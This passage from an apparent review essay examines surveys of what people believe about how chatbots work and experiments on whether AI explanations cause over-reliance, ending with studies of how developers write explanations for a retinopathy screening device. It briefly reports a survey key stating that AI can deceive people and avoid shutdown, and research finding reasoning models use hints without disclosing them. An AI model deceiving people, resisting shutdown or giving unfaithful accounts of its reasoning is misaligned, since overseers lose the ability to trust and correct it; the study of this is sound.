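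The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, although the word "exact" is still wrong. Someone who has watched a chatbot search the web and list the pages it reads has a reason to choose "looking up", and the supposedly correct answer leaves out the search. A better poll would have offered a fifth option, that the chatbot finds relevant pages and then writes an answer based on them.

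People don't seem to have gotten the idea from watching chatbots search, though. If they had, regular users should hold it more often than other people, but 44% of them did, almost exactly the same share as in the public as a whole. Regular users were also no better at choosing the correct answer, at 27%. Perhaps people carry the idea over from search engines, which they have used for decades. The 21% who believe chatbots follow a script have less reason to think so, although older customer-service bots did work that way.

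On another question, 51% knew that an AI "hallucinating" means that it makes things up. Another 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it means that too many questions have overwhelmed the AI. The post concludes that half the public doesn't understand that AI can invent facts. That goes too far, because the question tests jargon, and a person can know that chatbots make things up without ever having heard the word for it.

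### A test for students, and how quickly it aged

Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025), in *GenAI-101*, measured knowledge with a test of 14 questions, which is less crude than a single multiple-choice question. The questions covered topics such as how language models generate text and why they get multiplication wrong. They gave the test to 568 US undergraduates in March and May 2024. They also showed the students 17 tasks and asked how likely a chatbot was to do each correctly. To check the students' ratings, they gave the same tasks five times each to three chatbots, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini (then also known as Bard), and converted the average success rate to the students' five-point scale. A student counted as overestimating the chatbots on a task if their rating was more than one point too high.

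Most students overestimated more often than they underestimated. Students outside science and technology overestimated on 37% of tasks, compared with 32% for science and technology students. After controlling for degree subject, gender and frequency of chatbot use, each one-unit rise in a student's estimated knowledge, on the scale of the test's statistical model, went with about 6 percentage points less overestimation. Knowledge alone accounted for about 14% of the variation between students.

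Experience with chatbots helped less. More frequent users did slightly better on the knowledge questions, but among students with equal knowledge, the more frequent users overestimated slightly more. These results and the Searchlight poll, in which regular users knew no more than anyone else, suggest that people don't learn a chatbot's limits just by using it.

The researchers then sorted the students into three groups by their patterns of answers. One group, with 28% of the students, said that language models search a database for code, search their data for answers, and do multiplication step by step, as humans do. Students in this group rated chatbots "very likely" to succeed on most of the tasks. This is the best evidence here that the lookup belief goes with excessive expectations, but these students also believed that models reason like humans, and either belief could have raised their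 expectations. Some may have ticked "very likely" down the list without considering each task. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups, and one standard method suggested eight.

A larger problem is that the correct answers have changed. In 2024, 84% of students thought a chatbot was very likely to produce a correct list of five words with two *a*'s each, and the chatbots usually failed. Today's models do such tasks easily. Among users of ChatGPT-3.5, 44% thought it could probably name the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl. They were wrong because that model had no web access and its training data ended before the game, but they would be right about a chatbot with search. Even the multiplication answer seems more accurate now that many models write out their working before they answer. A student who gave the same answers in 2026 would score much higher without having learned more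 about AI.

Tests of what people know about AI's abilities therefore need an updated answer key every few months. The answers to questions about how models work, such as the database question, also go out of date, but more slowly.

### High scorers and self-declared experts

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) has a more representative sample and a weaker test. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the results. Respondents judged whether AI can already do each thing on a list. The firm classed the 24% who got 12 to 16 right as high scorers and the 15% who got seven or fewer right as low scorers. Respondents also rated their own knowledge.

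The two measures gave very different pictures. Of the high scorers, 45% said that they had only a basic understanding of AI. And people who called themselves advanced or expert often had opinions more like those of the low scorers:

| Opinion | High scorers | Low scorers | Self-rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as good as human experts will be prevented | 8% | 26% | 25% |
| AI far better than any human will be prevented | 15% | 31% | 36% |
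| AI as good as human experts will be developed | 86% | 59% | 71% |
| AI far better than any human will be developed | 77% | 54% | 59% |

Among the self-rated experts, 46% supported unrestricted AI development, as did 39% of the low scorers. Among the high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers.

The test's design may partly explain why people who understand AI appear more likely to fear it than people who only think they understand it. According to the answer key, AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half of respondents got either of these right. Someone who already fears AI will tend to say yes to both, and two extra points are enough to raise a score from 10 to 12, which moves a person from the moderate group to the high one. Also according to the key, AI cannot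 experience genuine emotions. That is the majority view, but it is a philosophical position, which makes it an odd question for a knowledge test.

Fear can't fully explain this, because high scorers were also more enthusiastic about some of the benefits. For example, 91% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. Low scorers were less convinced by most of the arguments for and against, perhaps because some of them weren't thinking hard about the questions.

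Careless answers may also explain some of the odd views of the self-declared experts. Among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Because nobody checks expertise in an online survey, people who agree with every statement will also be counted as experts.

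### What practitioners and the public disagree about

If self-rated experts are unreliable, researchers can instead ask people who work on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals) and 212 members of the public in 2025. It found that 83% of the public thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. An earlier and much larger Pew comparison, which the paper cites, also found that AI experts were more optimistic than the public.

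The practitioners were also far from united:

- On whether companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted work without consent, 64% of practitioners were against and 31% in favour. The public was 90% against and 4% in favour.
- On whether AI can be creative, most practitioners leaned towards no, but only 32% were strongly of that opinion, compared with 74% of the public.
- On whether AI will ever need protections like human rights, 42% of practitioners strongly rejected the idea, 17% rejected it more weakly and 21% were neutral. That leaves about a fifth who were open to it.
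- Looking to the future, 51% of practitioners expected AI's effect on society to be negative, so they were split almost down the middle.

Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to be better informed about the nature of AI, and that practitioners should listen more to people outside the industry. Their results give more support to the second recommendation. They asked for opinions, and a person who objects to companies using novels without permission may understand exactly how training works. Practitioners also disagreed with each other, which shows that expertise doesn't settle these questions. As Loakman and Lin point out, practitioners also have a financial interest in cheap training data. The 30% of public respondents who worked in technology outside AI did not answer significantly differently from the rest of the public.

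Loakman and Lin also used self-rated knowledge to decide who counted as a practitioner. Of the self-described academics and industry professionals, they kept only those who rated their own general and technical knowledge of AI at least 3 out of 5, which reduced the group from 102 to 76. After the invented executives, it is hard to have much faith in that filter. It can also exclude people who are modest about what they know. A 2020 Australian study that Loakman and Lin cite found that most participants understood AI well enough, even when they described themselves as lacking knowledge.

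The sample came from university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages can't be generalized to all practitioners or to any country's public. The largest gaps between the groups are probably real, but a difference of a few points between practitioners could easily disappear in another sample.

### Whether wrong beliefs go with more trust

*How do people think AI works?* argues that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but it is inferred from answers about how chatbots work, and the analysis doesn't compare those answers with any measure of trust.

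Two of the other studies offer some support. In the student test, students who knew less tended to overestimate more, and the group who confused chatbots with databases had the highest expectations. In the Bryson Gillette survey, low scorers were the only group whose first choice to decide how advanced AI should develop was the technology companies building it. However, someone can trust a company to make policy while doubting what its chatbot says about tax.

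There is at least as much evidence that trust depends on other things. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, men trusted AI more than women did but knew only slightly more about it, so knowledge is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Practitioners, who presumably know more than the public, have a more favourable view of AI's effects. Even among low scorers, 70% were concerned about AI's long-term impact.

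The UK survey provides stronger evidence. Enock and Margetts randomly assigned each participant two of the six topics, so people who rated chatbots on relationships should have had much the same beliefs about how chatbots work as those who rated them on health or the law. Yet 38% trusted chatbots on relationships, compared with at least 63% on each of the other topics. A general belief about how chatbots work can't explain that gap by itself. People seem to judge which kinds of questions a chatbot is likely to answer well, and they can do that, well or badly, even if their idea of how it works is completely wrong.

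These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of trust. The students estimated whether a chatbot would get a particular task right, and knowing how it works helps with that. The practitioners judged AI's effects on society, a judgement that also depends on values, interests and politics. The argument that ignorance leads to excessive trust is fairly strong for judgements about particular tasks but weak for judgements about AI's effects on society.

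People's answers to these surveys may not match how they use AI. A student who thinks a chatbot is very likely to be right may still check its answer if the grade matters, and one who understands next-token prediction may still copy the answer unchecked because the essay is due. None of these surveys recorded whether people accepted wrong answers they could have caught, which is what over-reliance means. Nearly half of Americans choose "database" when offered four options, but the surveys can't show whether that belief led any of them to use AI unwisely.

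Loakman and Lin came closest to measuring conduct at work. They asked people who used AI in their jobs whether their employer had endorsed or recommended it. Of these users, 43% of the public and 55% of practitioners had no endorsement, which could put confidential data at risk. Using a tool without endorsement does not necessarily break a rule, since some employers may not have written a policy. But if ignorance of AI were the main reason people used unapproved tools, practitioners should have been less likely than the public to use them.

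## Experiments on how people read explanations

Experiments can measure over-reliance directly because researchers know which answers are wrong and can show an explanation to only some participants. The explanations include charts of feature attributions, raw numbers from inside a system, and the reasons a language model writes next to its answer.

### Data scientists and planted mistakes

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested people who should find such charts easy. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave 11 data scientists the model, a tutorial and a tool for interpreting it. Five got SHAP, the feature-attribution method. The other six got a generalized additive model (GAM), which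 adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the tool can plot the curves directly.

The researchers had built the problems from the interviews into the exercise.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate data | Gave federal employees three labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
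| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

A data scientist with some experience could answer the last two questions without the charts. The charts mattered for finding the four flaws in the data, but on average each participant noticed just one, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any mention of confusion or suspicion. The participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

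The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. In charts of a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described what the score on the axis meant, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half didn't understand the score, and often confused it with the model's prediction. Defining an axis in a text box is harder than using a chart, so these figures probably understate how well participants could use the charts.

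About half of the survey's participants got false charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready to deploy. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it.

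Lack of knowledge explains part of this, because people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy. However, everyone had a tutorial that covered the charts, and some of the 11 said they trusted them because the tools are popular. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Martens and colleagues point out that SHAP, which usually has to approximate, can give different important features when it is run twice on the same case. People who accept the first chart without checking it won't discover this.

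### What people see in bare numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 US students on an AI course with 83 paid online participants who had no knowledge of AI. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its moves, one only announced them ("I will stand still"), and one displayed five unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the system's estimates of how good each possible move was, so they showed which move it favoured but not why.

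Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were. Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but considered it more intelligent. Many believed that they could use the numbers to find faults, at least in principle. A few had some basis for this belief, because they had worked out that the robot always picked the move with the highest number, but the others believed it without having worked this out.

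The untrained participants mostly preferred the announcements, which let them confirm that the robot was doing what it said. They had no clear favourite when judging intelligence, and some took their own confusion as a sign of it. One wrote that they "deemed it to be intelligent" because they could not understand the output.

Training in AI therefore changed how people interpreted the numbers but did not stop them from reading too much into them. These results reflect participants' impressions, though, and nobody had to make a decision based on the numbers. Participants also had to rank the robots without ties, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

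### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

Chatbots explain their answers in ordinary prose, so users don't need to know how to read a chart's axes, but they still have to judge whether a fluent explanation supports a correct answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people in the US on this. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old models.

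The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78% of the time. For people who read the standard explanations, the figure was 59 to 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

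On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models, to cover the whole range of confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% right. Someone who has learned from experience that chatbots are usually right would overestimate their accuracy on this test. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

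Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated a chatbot whose wording reflects its confidence, by selecting the responses in which the two matched. People then estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

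### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of links to sources. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered correctly half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The study measured the share of participants who ended up with the right answer.

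| Shown with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong, which increased over-reliance. Sources made people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

Explanations can still do more good than harm. In this experiment, an explanation raised accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, the net gain is 11*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*) points, which is positive if *p* is above about 0.3. Sources alone do better than an explanation alone only if the chatbot is right less than about 75% of the time. For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the table implies that people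 would get 65% of these questions right with the answer alone, 71% with sources, 75% with an explanation and 77% with both.

This calculation is rough because people might treat a more reliable chatbot differently. It also counts all mistakes equally, but a pharmacist who accepts one wrong dose may do more harm than many correct answers can make up for. That pharmacist would be better off with whatever catches the most errors.

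Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. Agreement with the wrong answer fell from 83.3% for consistent explanations to 69.7% for inconsistent ones. Contradictions therefore helped people reject wrong answers, but most still agreed. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, though, and those may have differed from the others in other ways.

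Other recent experiments have had similar results with different tasks. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), about 320 people made predictions with help from an AI. The persuasiveness of the explanations slightly affected how often people followed the AI but did not significantly affect their accuracy. People relied on the AI more when it gave neutral or mildly persuasive explanations than when it gave only a prediction, but the most persuasive explanations seem to have discouraged some people from relying on it.

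*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the same people's accuracy and confidence on visual puzzles as they received more help from an AI. They first solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose when they saw the answer but did not rise further with the explanation, while their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

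### What stated reasoning leaves out

The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave reasons why an answer was correct, but did not necessarily describe how the model had arrived at it. In a preliminary study, the researchers asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it reached its answers. Step-by-step maths was especially convincing. The three who most strongly rejected this idea all knew a lot about language models.

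A model's stated reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a remark to a question that should not affect the answer, such as that a professor favours option C. If the model answers B without the remark and C with it, the remark changed the answer, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports tests of this kind in which models often used such hints without mentioning them.

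A person who reads only the model's answer can't tell that a hint influenced it. Suppose the question is about chemistry, and the model writes four sound-looking steps that lead to C. The argument can seem complete without mentioning the professor's hint, because the steps don't depend on it. Even a chemist who checks every step will learn only whether the argument is good, not whether the hint affected the answer. To find that out, the reader would have to ask the question again without the hint, or look inside the model, as Anthropic's researchers did to check Claude's account of how it adds numbers. Kim and colleagues say that even developers find it extremely difficult to judge whether an explanation is faithful, especially without access to the model's internals.

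Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that newer products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. The summary can leave out something that the full reasoning mentioned.

Whether an explanation needs to describe how the model actually reached its result depends on what the reader wants to know. A student can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. But a rejected job applicant who suspects that the model took her age into account needs to know what actually determined the result, and she can't learn that from a well-written list of other reasons.

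### Looking for errors in the text

Several experiments have tested whether people notice visible faults in stated reasoning. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 paid online workers, who each judged one example: a picture, a description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left the reasoning intact in some examples and added a single type of error in the others. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

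People flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the examples without errors, so some of the 39% must have been lucky guesses. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" made people less alert. They flagged 40.5% of the examples with such phrases, 47% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Tone hardly changed how much they agreed with the model or trusted it.

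Missing steps are also the most common error in models' reasoning, according to Park and colleagues, who studied six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They say missing steps account for roughly 56 to 68% of the reasoning checked, but these figures may be shares of the errors, since they also report that only 23% of GPT-5.2's reasoning contained any error. GPT-5.2 also did the checking, although two people reviewed part of its work and mostly agreed.

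An explanation can leave out a step without being wrong. For example, someone explaining why it is wrong to push a person down the stairs doesn't need to say that falling hurts. Some participants may have noticed such omissions and reasonably decided they were not errors. The contradictions and inventions are therefore the fairer test, and participants missed about a third of them.

Participants who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without errors, while those who noticed one rated it at 1.99. This suggests that people lower their trust when they find a fault. Alternatively, those who already distrusted the model may have looked harder for errors, or people who disagreed with its moral verdict may have been quicker to call the reasoning flawed.

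A more structured layout may not help readers find errors in an AI's reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats, some of it with a deliberate error. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or broke the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led them to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often, and to trust the reasoning highly with little willingness to check it. A company that chooses a format by asking customers which one they like could end up with one that makes mistakes harder to find.

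### When explanations help

Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. The shares below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

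| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |

Arguments for and against the answer were the only type of explanation that clearly improved both figures. The argument for the answer alone made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

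Palod and colleagues criticize the full reasoning more harshly than these numbers justify. They say it increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47%, compared with 42% for the full reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments on both sides. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly, and with groups this small, the difference of 6.6 points could easily be due to chance.

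The experiments suggest that an explanation helps most when it exposes the model's error. People did better when the explanation contradicted itself or included the case against the answer, and worse when it argued fluently for a wrong answer. However, a model does not reliably contradict itself when it is wrong.

Checking also has to be easy. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work by Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only when it takes little effort. Kim and colleagues' results fit both claims. Their links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, and when Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, while people who had links but didn't click got 24.2% right. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about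 twice as long on each question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked.

Expertise in the subject seems to matter more than expertise in AI. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the model's reasoning or a summary of it helped most when people were familiar with the problem, while arguments on both sides helped most when they weren't confident they could solve it. The AI students knew how such systems work but still inferred too much from the numbers. Kaur and colleagues' more experienced data scientists did better, but they were experts in both the subject and AI.

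Lack of knowledge contributes to over-reliance, but a lesson on how language models work would fix only some of it. The lesson could correct the belief that a model's stated reasoning is a record of what it did. It wouldn't teach a history student enough physics to spot a wrong answer, or help the people who ignored Theta's links, since they already knew what a link was.

### A few minutes and a few dollars

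Most of these participants were paid to do short tasks online. Kim and colleagues paid theirs $3.75 for a task that took a median of 15 minutes, with no penalty for being wrong. Participants could write a follow-up question but never got a reply, and nobody told them which answers had been wrong. Park and colleagues showed each participant only one example. A doctor or loan officer who uses the same system for a year can learn where it fails, but only if someone tells them how the cases turned out.

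Theta and DeepSeek R1 answered half of the questions in these experiments wrong, because researchers need many wrong answers to measure over-reliance. Current chatbots are right far more often on questions like these, so people have fewer errors to catch but also less reason to stay alert. An experiment with eight questions can't show how carefully people check answers after a long run of correct ones.

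The setting affects how careful people are. When Kim and colleagues sat with participants and asked them to think aloud, the participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% online, where nobody was watching. Higher stakes might also make people more careful, while a busy workplace might make them less so.

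## Experiments on how developers write explanations

In those experiments, researchers wrote or chose the explanations and tested the readers. In real products, software developers with no training in explaining things to the public often write the explanations. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested what such developers write and whether a written policy improves it.

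The two experiments had a total of 194 participants from a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Most had already worked as software engineers or data scientists. The task was a homework assignment of about eight hours, and the researchers analysed only the submissions of students who agreed.

The participants had to explain a hypothetical low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. A nurse or volunteer would take the device to a mobile clinic or a patient's home and photograph the patient's eye. A model would then use the photo and the patient's age and gender to grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Participants got a trained model and a public set of eye images. They had to write a global explanation of the device in general, like one in a handbook, and individual explanations of single diagnoses,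 like one on a printout for a patient. They also had to assess how well they had complied with their policy.

The course had already taught them about explanation methods through 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab. It touched on the needs of different audiences, but mostly covered technical methods such as LIME and Anchors. Anchors looks for a part of the input that is enough to keep the model's prediction the same even if the rest changes. In a photo, it highlights patches. The course did not cover the disease or how clinicians talk to patients.

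### Six versions of a policy

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave each of 124 participants one of six policies. The short policy was one sentence from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in 2022. That sentence requires plain-language documentation, the name of the responsible organisation, and clear explanations of outcomes. The long policy added a list of specific requirements, including an eighth-grade reading level. Each length came in three versions, one giving the purpose as effective collaboration between humans and AI, one giving it as preserving people's dignity, and one giving no purpose. Participants had to discuss whether they had complied, but lost no marks if they hadn't.

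The table shows how many complied with each requirement, in the researchers' judgement. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the short and long policies.

| Requirement | Policy | Complied | Chance (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and the model's role | Both | 61% | 0.014 |
| Name the responsible organisation | Both | Almost none | 0.19 |
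| Explain individual results, at least to experts | Both | 68% | 0.76 |
| Make explanations clear to end users | Both | 2% | 0.97 |
| Give evidence of accuracy | Long only | 82% | 0.6 |
| State which personal data the model uses | Long only | Few | 0.046 |
| Describe limitations and misuse | Long only | Few | 0.0000002 |
| Say how to reduce the effect of limitations | Long only | Few | 0.0001 |
| Say how to report misuse and harm | Long only | Few | 0.0008 |

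The long policy clearly led more people to cover the last three items, although compliance was still low. The results for personal data and the system description are weaker. With nine tests, a few small p-values can occur by chance, and neither result passes the corrected threshold of about 0.006 (the usual 0.05 divided by nine). The stated purpose affected only one item. Participants whose policy mentioned collaboration disclosed more limitations, and that result only just passes, at p = 0.005.

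Participants mostly wrote what they already knew how to produce. Giving a detailed requirement for clear language, with a target reading level, made no detectable difference, and evidence of accuracy was common whether or not the policy required it.

Participants also tended to overrate their own compliance, according to a separate analysis of the first experiment, *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025). Of those with the short policy, 58% claimed that their explanation was effective for the policy's purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one, even though only the long policy required evidence of this. Perhaps the long policy made people more aware of what they had left out.

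The two analyses don't always agree. Nahar and colleagues found that 21% of participants reported the model's performance for separate groups of patients, while Tjaden found 50% for a similar category. Some of these percentages evidently depend on how the researchers defined and coded the categories.

### How the explanations failed

Most participants meant to write for people outside computing. In the first experiment, 81% named medical professionals as an audience and 48% named patients. But over half of participants aimed a single explanation at two or more audiences, and the researchers found no clear link between the audience participants named and what they wrote.

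One participant ran SHAP on an eye image and printed only the values for the top row of pixels, as an array of numbers, leaving out the rest of the eye. Nahar and colleagues attributed this to not understanding the method. Such mistakes were rare. Much more often, participants used a method competently but didn't help the reader understand the result. Almost all the individual explanations (98%) included a photo with highlighted pixels or boxes, and many didn't describe how to read it. Anchors, which participants had just practised in the lab, was the most popular method, at 63%.

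The most common failure was to write for other developers. In their global explanations, 59% of participants included a confusion matrix (a table of predicted grades against true ones), and 79% gave Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the model agrees with the true grades beyond chance. An invented example shows why kappa is little use to a nurse. Suppose the device screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. It misses 20 of those and flags 40 healthy people, so it is right 94% of the time. If it had flagged the same number of people at random, it would have been right about 66.8% of the time. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.82.

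A data scientist might be pleased with 0.82, but a nurse would want to know that about 1 in 39 of the people the device clears have the disease and nearly 1 in 5 of those it flags don't. The better global explanations described errors this way, as false negatives and false positives.

Other explanations were free of machine-learning terms but required medical knowledge. The researchers accepted medical language in handbooks for nurses, but not in handouts for patients. A patient can't be expected to know terms like "proliferative diabetic retinopathy". One of the better handouts used the term but explained that new, abnormal blood vessels were growing in the retina and could cause blindness. It then told the patient to "seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist".

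Many of the other explanations lacked a sentence like that last one. Nahar and colleagues judged that 66% of participants failed to connect their explanations to how people would use the device. Some handbooks reported that the model was less accurate for certain groups of patients but didn't advise the nurse to take more care with those patients. Most participants in the first experiment didn't mention that a grade of 2 was the least likely to be correct. Few handouts said what the result meant for the patient or what to do next.

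Only three of the 124 participants in the first experiment wrote descriptions that the researchers considered broadly understandable. One compared the device to "a helpful friend who sorts out pictures". The comparison is easy to follow, but it doesn't help a patient decide whether to see a doctor.

Even the handouts that avoided all these failures contained more than clinicians wanted. Some explained how to read the highlighted photo, when it might have been better to leave the photo out, or to show reference pictures of each stage of the disease so that patients could compare their own eye. By contrast, the Norwegian clinicians who worked with the cerebral palsy system asked to see the model's input. They had to make their own judgement about the infant, whereas a patient with a printout mainly has to decide whether to make an appointment.

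### What enforcement changed

The second experiment had a single condition and 70 new participants. This time the researchers enforced the policy more strictly. They also told participants that the handbook was for nurses and volunteers and the handout was for patients.

Formal compliance rose, but most of the explanations still suited neither audience. Of the four kinds of failure, only the lack of connection to the clinic became significantly less common, especially in the handbooks. Nahar and colleagues credit enforcement for this, since even people who only want to meet the requirements have to think about how the device could go wrong in use before they can write about harms and how to report them.

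That is plausible, but the new instructions about the audience may also have helped, since someone told to write a handbook for nurses is more likely to think about a nurse's work. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Still, neither enforcement nor a named audience did much to reduce the technical and medical language.

Enforcement works best on things that are easy to check. An instructor or auditor can quickly see whether a handbook has a paragraph on limitations, and a developer can add one in ten minutes. But to write clearly for patients, the developer has to imagine reading the text without knowing what a model is. Nahar and colleagues draw on Flower and Hayes, who studied how people write and concluded that "people only solve the problems they define for themselves". A developer who defines the problem as covering every item in the policy can solve it without thinking about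 patients.

In the first experiment, almost all participants described difficulty writing clearly and accessibly, so they lacked the skill more than awareness of the problem. One worried that simpler wording would lose critical information. Others may not have considered clear writing their job. One complained that compliance took time and caused stress, and argued that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

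The requirement to name the responsible organisation is a useful check on how much ignorance explains. It takes one line and no knowledge of medicine or teaching, and it was in the policy's first sentence, yet almost nobody did it. Inattention seems a better explanation than lack of knowledge. (The device was also hypothetical, so participants may simply have had no company to name.)

### Whether students can stand in for a company

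One objection is that a company selling a medical device would not leave its explanations to a developer who had eight hours for the task. It would have designers, clinical advisers and regulatory staff, and it would need clearance from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Its developers would probably know more about the disease and meet more of the device's users.

Nahar and colleagues accept much of this, and even say that a cynic could read the experiment as confirming the cliché that developers lack empathy for users. They reply that most software projects have no access to experts in explaining AI to the public, and that regulating everyday AI products as heavily as medical devices and aviation would be too expensive, even though these products can do harm. Policymakers and companies hope that short statements of principle will work for these products instead, and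 the experiment tests that hope. The participants may also have been better prepared than many practitioners, because the course had primed them to think about responsible AI.

This is a good defence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the choice of device suggests. The results are weak evidence about established medical device companies, although Nahar and colleagues point out that the explanations for one commercial retinopathy device are also limited. The results are better evidence about a small company whose developers add an AI feature and write the help page themselves.

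A smaller experiment with professionals suggests that experience alone doesn't make developers write well. In *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026), six people with 3 to 15 years of experience in software answered questions from users of ordinary software. They received the correct content as bullet points, so they only had to put it into words. Each wrote three explanations by hand and three with a tool that used an LLM to draft the text and check it against a guideline for clear writing. Seventeen readers then compared 12 pairs of these explanations. They preferred the version written with the tool in 117 of 204 comparisons and the one written by hand in 54, with 33 ties.

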